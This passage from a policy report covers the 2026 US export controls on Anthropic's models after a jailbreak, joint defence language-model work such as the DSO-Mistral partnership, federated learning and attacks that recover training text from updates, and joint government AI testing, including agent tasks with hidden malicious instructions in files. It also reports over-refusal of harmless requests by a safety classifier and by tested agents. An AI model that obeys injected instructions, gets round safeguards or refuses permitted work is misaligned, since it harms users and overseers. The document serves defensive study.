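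The letter cited national security without describing the danger, so the public learned the government's reasons mostly from officials. Sacks called the jailbreak a route to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China could use the flaw to access Mythos's abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) notes that this rests on anonymous sources.

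In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the best argument for acting so fast. If officials believe that a flaw gives foreigners access to dangerous capabilities, they can stop the transfer first and settle the technical dispute later. A public consultation would have given attackers weeks to use the flaw. Anthropic had also given officials reason to worry, since it considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

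Anthropic disputed the facts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but they concern the specific evidence behind the order, and the government published nothing comparable to rebut them.

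More than 80 security professionals, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. They argued that the order hampered people who find and repair software flaws, while the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, which was not far behind, remained freely available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings called the order an "own goal". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that broad restrictions could split teams that rely on non-American engineers and slow their repairs.

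Some critics suspected a political motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recalls that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Later in June, however, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, according to SC Media UK, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

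The legal basis was also weak in places. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. On 23 June the legal software company Legion sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. The controls ended a week later, apparently before any court had decided whether using a model remotely is an export.

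On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the flaw, though officials may have had secret information suggesting otherwise. In any case, a nationality rule was a poor response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and British network defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else.

William Reinsch, who once ran the American dual-use controls, is unsure that a good option existed. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that weak controls let rivals obtain military technology, while strict ones cost American companies revenue and push buyers towards foreign suppliers. He cites communications satellites as one precedent. Congress placed them under the arms rules in 1999, after a scandal over American companies' technical help to Chinese rocket engineers. A European manufacturer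 then advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. Congress let most satellites return to the dual-use list in 2013. A company using a language model over a network may need only days to change supplier, while a satellite operator needs years.

### How the controls ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first loosened the order on 26 June, when he let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of "trusted partners" made up of over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Reddie reports that his letter also exempted the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic. This may be the episode's most useful precedent for a joint laboratory, because the government approved institutions together with their foreign staff instead of judging each person separately.

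Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

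Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government: to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, to provide staff and computing power for joint security research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

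Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. SC Media UK links this to a new system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic's account mentions only the changes to its safeguards.

### What allies learned

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore its access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security now use the most capable models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider. The European Commission asked that the controls not be discriminatory.

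British testers had helped to examine the models before release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the UK AI Security Institute was among a handful of organisations with early access to both. Published accounts of the order mention no exception for allied governments, so the institute presumably lost access with everyone else. The June commitments on early testing were made only to the American government. In September Anthropic reportedly withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift". The June controls were no longer in force, so they cannot have forced Anthropic to withhold the model.

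Countries responded to the order differently. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, expected export controls to keep shaping access to leading models and planned to use several suppliers. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against seeing the order as a deliberate weapon against allies, since it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. He is probably right, as the order affected Americans too. But whatever the motive, allies face the same problem if their network defenders lose a tool overnight.

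### The AUKUS exemption

Britain and Australia already had an exemption from American export licences, but it applied to the arms regulations, not the rules at issue here. The State Department brought this AUKUS exemption into force on 1 September 2024 as section 126.7 of those regulations. It lets approved organisations in the three countries exchange many military items, technical data and defence services without a separate licence for each transfer.

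The sender and recipient must be registered American exporters or "authorised users" that the governments have vetted. The transfer must stay within the three countries, and the item must not appear on the Excluded Technology List, which contains many missile, stealth and nuclear-weapon technologies. Classified material still needs the usual security clearances and protected networks.

The exemption could save a language model project months. An American contractor might fine-tune a model on unclassified sonar manuals that are subject to arms export controls, then send the weights to an authorised British company. The British company could not use the same exemption to pass them on to a French subcontractor. If the manuals covered a missile excluded from the exemption, the partners would have to apply for licences.

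The Australian government expected the exemption to cover over 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that fall under the arms rules. During the consultation, defence companies complained that the list of exclusions was too long. The complaint has some merit for AUKUS Pillar II, which includes work on hypersonic missiles, but the list does not obviously cover language models themselves.

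None of this helped in June 2026, because Commerce issued its order under the dual-use rules. Commerce had relaxed those rules for Britain and Australia in April 2024, but it can still impose a new requirement on a particular company by letter. While the order was in force, a British naval laboratory could have received American sonar data under the exemption but could not have used Fable to debug the program that read the data.

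### China's draft controls

The American order of June stopped both remote use of models by foreigners and installation overseas, but China has proposed restricting only the second. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under the draft, a foreign researcher could send questions to a restricted model on a server in China, but a company would need a licence to install the same model in Singapore.

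The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It would simplify licensing for other open-source exports, which implies that developers may still need approval before first releasing a restricted model's weights. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

Many foreign programmes depend on such releases. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme has built on Qwen, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under the draft, Singapore would keep the copies it already has, but Chinese officials could delay or refuse the release of a successor. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

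## Building a model together

Singapore's national research programme built its latest language model on Alibaba's Qwen, but the country's defence ministry chose a French supplier, Mistral. DSO National Laboratories built the ministry's model with Mistral, apparently without the French state. The Singaporean and French governments also run a defence AI laboratory together, but it mostly studies drones and cameras, and public documents suggest it did not produce the ministry's model.

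### The Singapore-France laboratory

Singapore and France have done defence research together since 1997 under a framework called SAFARI, which had produced more than 70 projects by 2023. On 19 April that year the two defence ministries agreed to add an AI laboratory, the first that Singapore's ministry, MINDEF, had set up in Singapore with another country. MINDEF and the French Defence Innovation Agency steer the laboratory. Its researchers come mainly from Temasek Laboratories at the National University of Singapore and from CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research.

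Building a model together is collaboration in the strict sense. At the joint lab set up by the French and Singaporean defence ministries, a joint team carries out every project, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *France and Singapore Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab*. The ministry expected the work to lead to studies and, "if necessary", models or demonstrators, so a finished model was optional from the start.

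*Artificial Intelligence Program*, by IPAL, the French-Singaporean computing laboratory that hosts the work, describes a renewable five-year programme and its first three projects. One develops fast, energy-efficient vision systems for poor visibility, and another helps a single operator control a swarm of drones.

Only the project on trustworthy automated programming involves LLMs. To prove that a program is safe, engineers normally need a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of what the program should do. Writing one for a large program takes a lot of skilled labour. The researchers want safe and secure software without such long specifications, and they see promise in LLMs' ability to generate code. IPAL does not mention training a new LLM for this, and the team could probably use an existing one.

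In the summer of 2025 the laboratory presented its results at an invitation-only workshop held near Paris at AMIAD, the French ministry's AI agency. One of the organisers' goals was to show that both ministries' money was going to work of interest to both, according to the workshop's website, WDAI 2025 (2025). The programme lists talks on the three original projects and on a fourth, about how drones in a swarm perceive their surroundings and navigate. Mistral gave a keynote, and the last discussion was about a "Joint Lab 2.0".

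On 30 May 2025 the French and Singaporean defence ministers signed a letter of intent to bring military users and companies into the laboratory's work. MINDEF's *Defence Deliverables Signed During President Emmanuel Macron's State Visit to Singapore* (2025) lists four uses: making sense of information, countering misinformation and disinformation, autonomous systems, and checking that AI systems work as intended. The first two are obvious tasks for a language model. MINDEF's summary includes no budget or list of participating companies.

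### How DSO came to work with Mistral

Singapore's defence ministry first contacted Mistral in 2024, when the company had about 20 employees. The ministry's message went to spam, and someone had to phone and ask the company to look for it, as Mistral's Geoff Soon recalls in Ang (2026), *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on 'sovereign AI'*.

MINDEF, the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) and DSO announced the partnership in March 2025. The partners would fine-tune Mistral's existing LLMs and develop a new mixture-of-experts model for local conditions. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter adds that the models had to run on networks separate from the internet.

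### How a mixture of experts works

An ordinary LLM uses all its weights to process each piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and adds a small component called a router. For each piece of text, the router scores all the experts, sends the piece only to the few with the highest scores and blends their outputs. The name is slightly misleading because engineers do not usually assign subjects to the experts. The experts specialise during training, often in ways that make little sense to a person.

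DSO and Mistral have not published the size of their model, but one of Mistral's own models shows the effect. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them, about a sixteenth, to process any one piece of text (Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*). By the rule of thumb used earlier, training such a model takes about a sixteenth of the computing power that an ordinary model of the same size would need.

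The mixture-of-experts design saves no memory, because the next piece of text may need any of the experts, so all of them must stay loaded. At two bytes per weight, Mistral Large 3 takes up 1,350 gigabytes and needs at least 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This suits a headquarters with its own data centre and many users, but the hardware would not fit on a drone.

Such models are also hard to train. If the router sends more text to a few experts early on, those experts improve fastest and receive still more text, while the others learn almost nothing. Engineers can push the router to spread text more evenly, but if they push too hard, it sends text to unsuitable experts. The experts also usually sit on different chips, so a poor layout leaves some expensive chips idle until others finish. Researchers have published remedies for these problems, but a team still has to find the settings that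 work for its own data and hardware, and DSO wanted Mistral's experience in doing this.

### What the partners contributed and achieved

Mistral supplied the training software, which it later built into a product called Forge. Mistral mentions the text from AI Singapore but no classified military text, and the partners may not have needed any at this stage. Since DSO can run the model on its own premises, its staff could later fine-tune it on classified documents without showing them to Mistral.

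The reported results come from Mistral, which claims "leading performance in its class" on tests in Southeast Asian languages but does not give scores or name the tests. The model's size is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which class Mistral means. Mistral's other claim, that the model met DSO's threshold for operational use, is more informative because DSO would bear the consequences of a poor model, though DSO has not published the threshold either.

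Mistral's work with HTX on the Phoenix models is much better documented. Ray and colleagues, who work at HTX and Mistral, describe adapting an existing Mistral model into Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, which has 123 billion weights and handles both text and images. They trained it on another trillion pieces of text and image data, then on 250 billion more to help it handle long documents. By the usual rule of thumb, these two stages took about 9 × 10^23 operations, which would take roughly 900 chips a month at the speed assumed earlier. The report credits 19 people at HTX and 8 at Mistral, and HTX paid for the work.

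The team then fine-tuned Phoenix on Singaporean laws, policies and scenes. Local annotators corrected vague image captions, for example by changing "Fire Engine" to "Electric Pump Ladder". On the team's own test of Singaporean law, Phoenix scored 86%, against 61% for a similarly sized Qwen model. On a general test of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 87% and Phoenix 59%. The law test probably overstates Phoenix's advantage, since the same team wrote the test and chose the training data, although it removed text that overlapped with the test. Even so, the results plausibly show that a small state can make a foreign model much better at local matters but still depends on others for general ability.

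The work with the defence bodies has since moved towards smaller models and agents. DSO and Mistral are developing small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field, where a large mixture-of-experts model would be unsuitable. DSTA's newer project with Mistral covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using digital tools, and includes methods to evaluate, monitor and govern them. Neither project has published results.

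### What the governments did and what the company did

The two governments created the laboratory, pay for it and choose its direction. Singapore's government also commissioned the language models and supplied staff, problems to work on and some of the data. Mistral contributed software, base models and engineers as a commercial supplier.

The French government is also a Mistral customer. AMIAD signed a memorandum with the company in March 2025, as the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced, and the ministry's broader deal followed in January 2026. French officials may have encouraged Mistral to work with Singapore, or had to approve some of what it exported, but no published document shows that they directed or funded the DSO model. The model therefore falls outside the definition of a joint programme between states, although it is the closest thing to one that anyone has publicly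 described in defence.

A common supplier may still bring the two armed forces closer together. If Mistral's engineers solve a training problem for DSO, they can use the solution in Paris, unless the contract forbids it, and neither government has to show the other anything. But neither government can be sure what the company learns from one customer and applies for the other.

### Three ways to share

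Two governments that wanted to build a language model themselves would have to decide what to share. They could give each other access to their data, exchange trained models, or start from the same base model and fine-tune it separately. Armed forces already share data and trained models with each other, though for vision models rather than language models.

| Method | What a partner receives | What it can learn about the other |
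|---|---|---|
| Open the data for training | A model trained on the other's records | What the records cover, and possibly some of their contents |
| Exchange trained models | The other's weights | What the other's model can do and where it fails |
| Fine-tune a common base separately | Nothing, unless the partners choose to swap results | Little beyond the strengths and flaws of the base model |

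### Opening the data

Ukraine decided in March 2026 to let partners train models on its battlefield data. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called this a world first. The result is Avengers Labs, the platform that Britain gained access to in August. It holds images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, but no collection of text.

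Denmark followed on 18 November. Its defence minister signed a letter of intent with Ukraine on AI and data, and the Danish Defence AI Centre signed a separate agreement for access to the platform. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) explains that partners train, fine-tune and evaluate models inside a secure environment without direct access to the dataset. Denmark can then use the results in its own defence systems.

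Ukraine keeps the only full copy of the data and Denmark adds no comparable dataset, so Denmark gets access but the two states don't pool their data. This arrangement protects Ukraine from a partner that might lose the images or pass them on. Private companies can also apply for access, but Ukraine rejects any whose owners or managers have Russian links, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

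A Danish engineer can still learn a good deal from a model's performance. If it becomes excellent at spotting one type of vehicle but stays poor at another, the engineer can guess which type appears more often in the footage. Ukraine can see what the Danes want to detect. It might also be able to inspect their models, depending on how the platform separates its users, which the ministry has not explained.

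A text version of Avengers Labs would be riskier because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word. A model that marks tanks in pictures outputs boxes and labels, and it would be hard to recover a clear training photograph from it. If Denmark trained a language model on Ukrainian radio messages and took the weights home, its engineers could search the model for names, places and call signs. Ukraine would have to test each model for memorized passages before sharing it, and a test can miss some of them.

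### Exchanging trained models

The AUKUS partners tried the second method on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, in southern England. British, American and Australian drones and other equipment worked together as a swarm to detect and track military targets. The partners exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight, according to the US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. The department called this the first time the three countries had used jointly developed AI on each other's autonomous systems for reconnaissance.

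The trial did not involve a language model, and the announcement gives no detection rates or number of aircraft. The trial does show why exchanging models is attractive. If an Australian drone meets a vehicle that only the British model recognises, the crew can load the British model instead of waiting for data, annotation and training. The three countries also shared some of the underlying data, so the Upavon trial did not test exchanging weights alone.

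A partner with a copy of the weights can test the model as often as it likes to find out which vehicles the model misses, in what light and under what camouflage. Close allies can use this to warn one another about the gaps, but if they fall out, each knows how to hide from the other's drones. The equivalent for a language model would be a list of prompts that make it misread an order or ignore a warning.

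The partners would also need compatible systems. A drone can carry two unrelated detectors and compare the boxes they draw. Unrelated language models can similarly exchange text, but engineers cannot combine the weights of two models with different designs simply by averaging them. Partners therefore have good reason to agree on a common base model before they begin.

### Fine-tuning a common base separately

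French and Singaporean forces are already close to this third arrangement, because both use Mistral's models. Each state could fine-tune its own copy on secret documents without telling the other anything.

If France and Singapore later wanted to share more, they could do so selectively. Engineers often leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which may be less than a hundredth of the base model's size. France could give Singapore an adapter for translating naval terms and keep another for intelligence reports. An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, so it matters that both states have the same supplier. It can also leak information from the sender's documents, because it was trained only on them and the recipient can compare the model's answers with and without it.

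Separate fine-tuning protects secrets far better than the other two methods, but the partners gain the least from each other's data. They also inherit the same faults from the base model. An attacker who finds a prompt that confuses the model in Paris will probably try it in Singapore, where fine-tuning may not have removed the weakness.

### How federated learning works

Federated learning aims to train a shared model on every party's data without moving that data. McMahan and colleagues introduced its best-known form in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). A coordinator sends every party the same model. Each party trains it for a while on its own data and returns the changed weights, or only the changes. The coordinator averages what it receives and sends out the updated model for another round.

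The average gives more influence to parties with more data:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is party k's value for a given weight after training, n_k is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records for all parties. The coordinator repeats the calculation for every weight in the model.

Suppose three states hold 1, 3 and 6 million records. After a round of training, their values for one weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5.

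| State | Records | Share of the total | Value reached | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 3 million | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| C | 6 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Shared model | 10 million | 1 | | 0.44 |

The shared value is 0.44, much closer to C's than to A's. An equal average would have given about 0.37. If A changes its value by 0.1, the shared value moves by 0.01, while the same change by C moves it by 0.06. If A's records are in a language that the others rarely use, the shared model may work poorly for A even though A took part in every round.

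The formula also gives states a reason to exaggerate how many records they have. If A claimed 6 million records instead of 1 million, the shared value would fall to 0.36. B and C could not check the claim without seeing A's data, which federated learning is meant to keep private. Even honest states might disagree about what counts as a record, since a one-line radio message and a hundred-page report could each count as one. Partners can choose other proportions, such as equal shares, but equal shares would give a state with a few thousand poor records as much influence as one with millions of good ones.

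### Training language models this way

Sending a large model between countries is less of a problem than it used to be. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, and a step may take only seconds. Sending the 70-billion-weight model described earlier over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes, so countries cannot exchange it after every step. Newer methods let each site train for hundreds of steps between exchanges.

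Charles and colleagues tested one of these methods, DiLoCo, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They found that with careful tuning it could match or beat ordinary training, and that it did better relative to ordinary training as models grew. In *Photon* (2025), Sani and colleagues used a federated system to train models with up to 7 billion weights, which predicted text at least as well as centrally trained ones. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model ten times that size, which participants trained over the ordinary internet without having to trust one another.

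These results make it plausible that several states could train a useful LLM in separate data centres. They are weaker evidence about secret data, because the experiments mostly divided up public text. Two intelligence services would have material that differs in language, format and subject. Their copies of the model could diverge between exchanges, and the average of two good models might then be worse than either.

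*FlexOlmo* (2025), by Shi and colleagues, instead uses a mixture of experts. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains one additional expert on its own data, without having to coordinate with the others. The developers then combine the experts into one model. On average, this improved the public model's results by 41% in relative terms across 31 tests. An owner can also have its expert removed later, which would help with one of the hardest parts of an agreement between states, the terms for leaving. But a former partner that kept a copy of the full model could still use the removed expert.

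### What the updates reveal

Even if each state keeps its data at home, the model updates it shares can reveal that data, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the training text from them. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov and colleagues recovered up to 128 passages at a time almost perfectly from the updates of language models such as Llama 2. *ReCIT* (2025) extends such attacks to efficient fine-tuning, in which engineers train only a small set of weights, and recovers both personal details and the text around them. Its attacker first tampers with the shared base model, which the state supplying that model in a joint programme would be well placed to do.

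An update is harder to decode if it combines hundreds of steps and many thousands of documents. Published attacks usually work best on a single step and a small batch, so their results may overstate the danger to a large programme. But an intelligence service could spend far more on an attack than a university group, and would be satisfied with recovering one name from a million pages.

Partners have two main defences. They can add random noise to their updates, which hides individual records but makes the model less accurate. They can also encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only the total. The second defence fails with only two partners. If A and B from the example trained a model without C, the shared value would be 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35. A knows its own value and the two shares, so it can calculate B's value as (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.4. With three partners, A can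 work out only the combined contribution of B and C, unless one of them helps it.

For two governments, federated learning offers less secrecy than its name might suggest, and separate fine-tuning is probably better for their most sensitive text. A larger group of allies has more reason to try federated learning, especially with material such as technical manuals, where a leaked paragraph would do limited harm. The group would also have to guard against a member that corrupts the shared model, a danger closely related to poisoned training data. No group of states seems to have announced a defence LLM trained by federated learning. The AUKUS partners jointly retrained models in flight, but have not said whether they exchanged updates or data to do so.

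### Joint work outside Western alliances

There is no substantial public record of the Chinese and Russian governments building a language model together for defence, intelligence or weapons science, although their strong AI researchers and close military ties make them the obvious candidates for a comparable programme.

Existing cooperation between Russia and China is mostly coordination. In July 2026 they and more than 25 other states signed an agreement to create a world organisation for AI cooperation, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Россия и Китай договорились обмениваться опытом регулирования искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reports that in October the Russian and Chinese heads of government agreed to follow AI development jointly and share experience in regulating it. Neither commitment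 requires the two countries to exchange data or train a model.

Zhang Zhehao, an official of an AI industry association in Shenzhen, was more specific at a forum in Kazan, Russia, in August. He suggested combining China's experience of applying AI with Russia's strength in mathematics and basic science. Sputnik's *专家：俄中在AI领域的合作将惠及两国人民，并能成为两国战略技术伙伴关系的新方向* (2026) lists his proposed fields as industry, public services and science. Science could include sensitive research, but he did not propose military work, and an industry association cannot commit either government.

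Both governments could easily keep a military project secret, and Russian and Chinese state media have little reason to expose one. Russia may also have less need for a formal programme because its engineers can download Qwen or another Chinese open-weight model and fine-tune it on Russian military text without asking Beijing. China would then supply the base model but learn nothing about what Russia did with it.

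## Testing models together when the material is secret

Governments may still test a language model together when they will not build one together, because testing requires no joint ownership or exchange of training data. Joint testing is also the only kind of work on LLMs that several governments have publicly done as a group. Those tests used mostly public questions, and the work becomes much harder when a question or the model's answer is secret.

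### How a joint test runs

The partners first choose a model. An open-weight model is the simplest choice because each partner can run its own copy, while using a closed model requires the company's consent and usually its servers. The partners then agree on what to measure and which tasks to use. They often translate a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. One or more partners run the tasks and the answers are then scored. A short program can check a sum, but a person or a second language model has to score free text. Finally, the partners compare their scores and try to explain the differences.

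Test results depend partly on how testers word the prompt, how long they let the model write, and what "temperature" they set, which controls how random the output is. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance of the international network of government AI institutes, advises testers to use the same scoring rules for every model. It is more flexible about prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of what another can do. In sensitive fields, the most a model can do usually matters more than its typical performance, because an attacker will keep rewording a question until it works.

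### The network's three exercises

| Date | Models | Subjects | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 14, in one of three tests | US, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks, cyber security | 10 | Singapore and Britain, with reruns by Australia and Japan |
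| July 2025 | Six unnamed models, two of them as judges | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyber security | 9 | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts met weekly and tested the same open-weight model on the same public benchmarks. On school mathematics, Singapore at first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, and traced the difference to how their programs extracted the model's final answer and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

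The teams also gave the model a reading test and deliberately wrote different prompts for it. The Americans spent the longest on their prompt and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 with the American prompt, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. None of these scores was a mistake, so a government that sees only a partner's score cannot tell whether a low result is due to the model or the prompt.

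The second exercise focused on languages. The members produced 6,000 translated prompts, Singapore ran them in all ten languages, and native speakers reviewed the answers and the automated grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automated grades looked similar across languages, but that the reviewers found errors in several, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The cyber part was a modest example of one state trusting another with an unpublished test. France shared an internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts, and Britain ran each prompt ten times.

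In the third exercise, the models worked as agents with simulated tools such as email and file search. Each language had 156 tasks. Some were direct requests for help with a crime, and others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that the larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier conversational tests had reached about 99%, so the testers suggested that agents may be harder to keep safe.

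However, the low pass rates partly reflected incompetence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, if it could not operate the tools, so an incompetent agent could score as badly as a dangerous one. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judge models disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases on average over whether an agent had passed. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as benign. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, though not in Mandarin Chinese. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

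The cyber strand tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the limit on text processed per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra solutions. A higher temperature hurt only one of the models, which are anonymised, and the full report and UK AISI's summary disagree about which one. Luck mattered more than the settings did, and on the easier benchmark each model solved about half of the puzzles in only some of its ten attempts. The fraud and leakage results came from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages are best treated as noise.

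### A new name and a narrower purpose

When the network started, its International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, the UK government announced. The new focus is the science of measurement. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the American view that participation should promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". (NIST is the US standards agency that houses the country's AI testing centre.)

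Ten members with different policies on AI can probably agree more easily on how to measure a model than on how safe it should be. By early 2026 they had agreed on eight points, such as stating the purpose of a test in advance and reporting uncertainty. They had not agreed on what information to share or withhold, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

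The good-practice paper of July 2026 is narrower still. It covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks, but not interpreting results, testing safeguards, or running experiments that measure whether people do better at a task with a model's help. A government worried about biological weapons needs all three. The paper also leaves most questions about agents to other guidance, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the members plan to turn to agents next.

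### Why sensitive fields are harder

A good test of whether a model can help with a nuclear or biological weapon may need exact questions and correct answers about how to make one. Unlike the answers to a mathematics benchmark, these would amount to a partial manual. Even without the answers, a question written by a weapons designer shows which step the designer considers difficult.

Detailed results are also risky. If a report showed that a model failed at nine steps in making a pathogen and succeeded at the tenth, a hostile group would know which model to use and what to ask it. The model's answers need protection too, since one might correctly combine public facts into something officials would classify.

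Governments still have good reason to run such tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute points out that state testers can use national security information that other testers lack. But a weapons laboratory's best questions are also the riskiest to share with the network, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons. Sharing them could conflict with both secrecy law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

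*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's post for the network, sorts recipients into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who must fix the model. It would let vetted recipients see dangerous test sets if they need to, and give everyone else a description of how the testers built and checked them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes similar levels for biology. These schemes help partners decide who may see what, but a partner outside the trusted group still has to accept the result without being able to check it.

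### Ways to protect questions and results

The simplest protection is to report only whether a model passed. A partner runs its secret questions and says whether the score crossed an agreed threshold, so outsiders don't see how the model answered each question. Nuclear inspectors have used the same idea. From 2007 Britain worked with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on a device that measures radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light. The two countries built it together because each had to trust the light without seeing the measurement.

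Partners on a language model test would need similar trust in the scoring program. Suppose the network had set a pass mark of 95% for its mathematics test in 2024. On the first scores, the same model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. Once Singapore's score was corrected, the model would have passed there too, but it would still have failed in Britain by less than the margin of error. The teams found the problem with Singapore's first score only by reading one another's code and logs, which pass-or-fail reporting would hide. Partners could reduce this risk by rehearsing on public questions before switching to the secret ones.

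A second solution is to use testers with security clearance, who can see both the questions and the answers. This is the most informative kind of test, but few people qualify to run it, and they cannot show outsiders their evidence. In a joint test, each state must also accept the other's clearances and have legal authority to share the material. Britain and the United States have this authority for nuclear weapon design under their 1958 agreement, but most other American allies have no such agreement.

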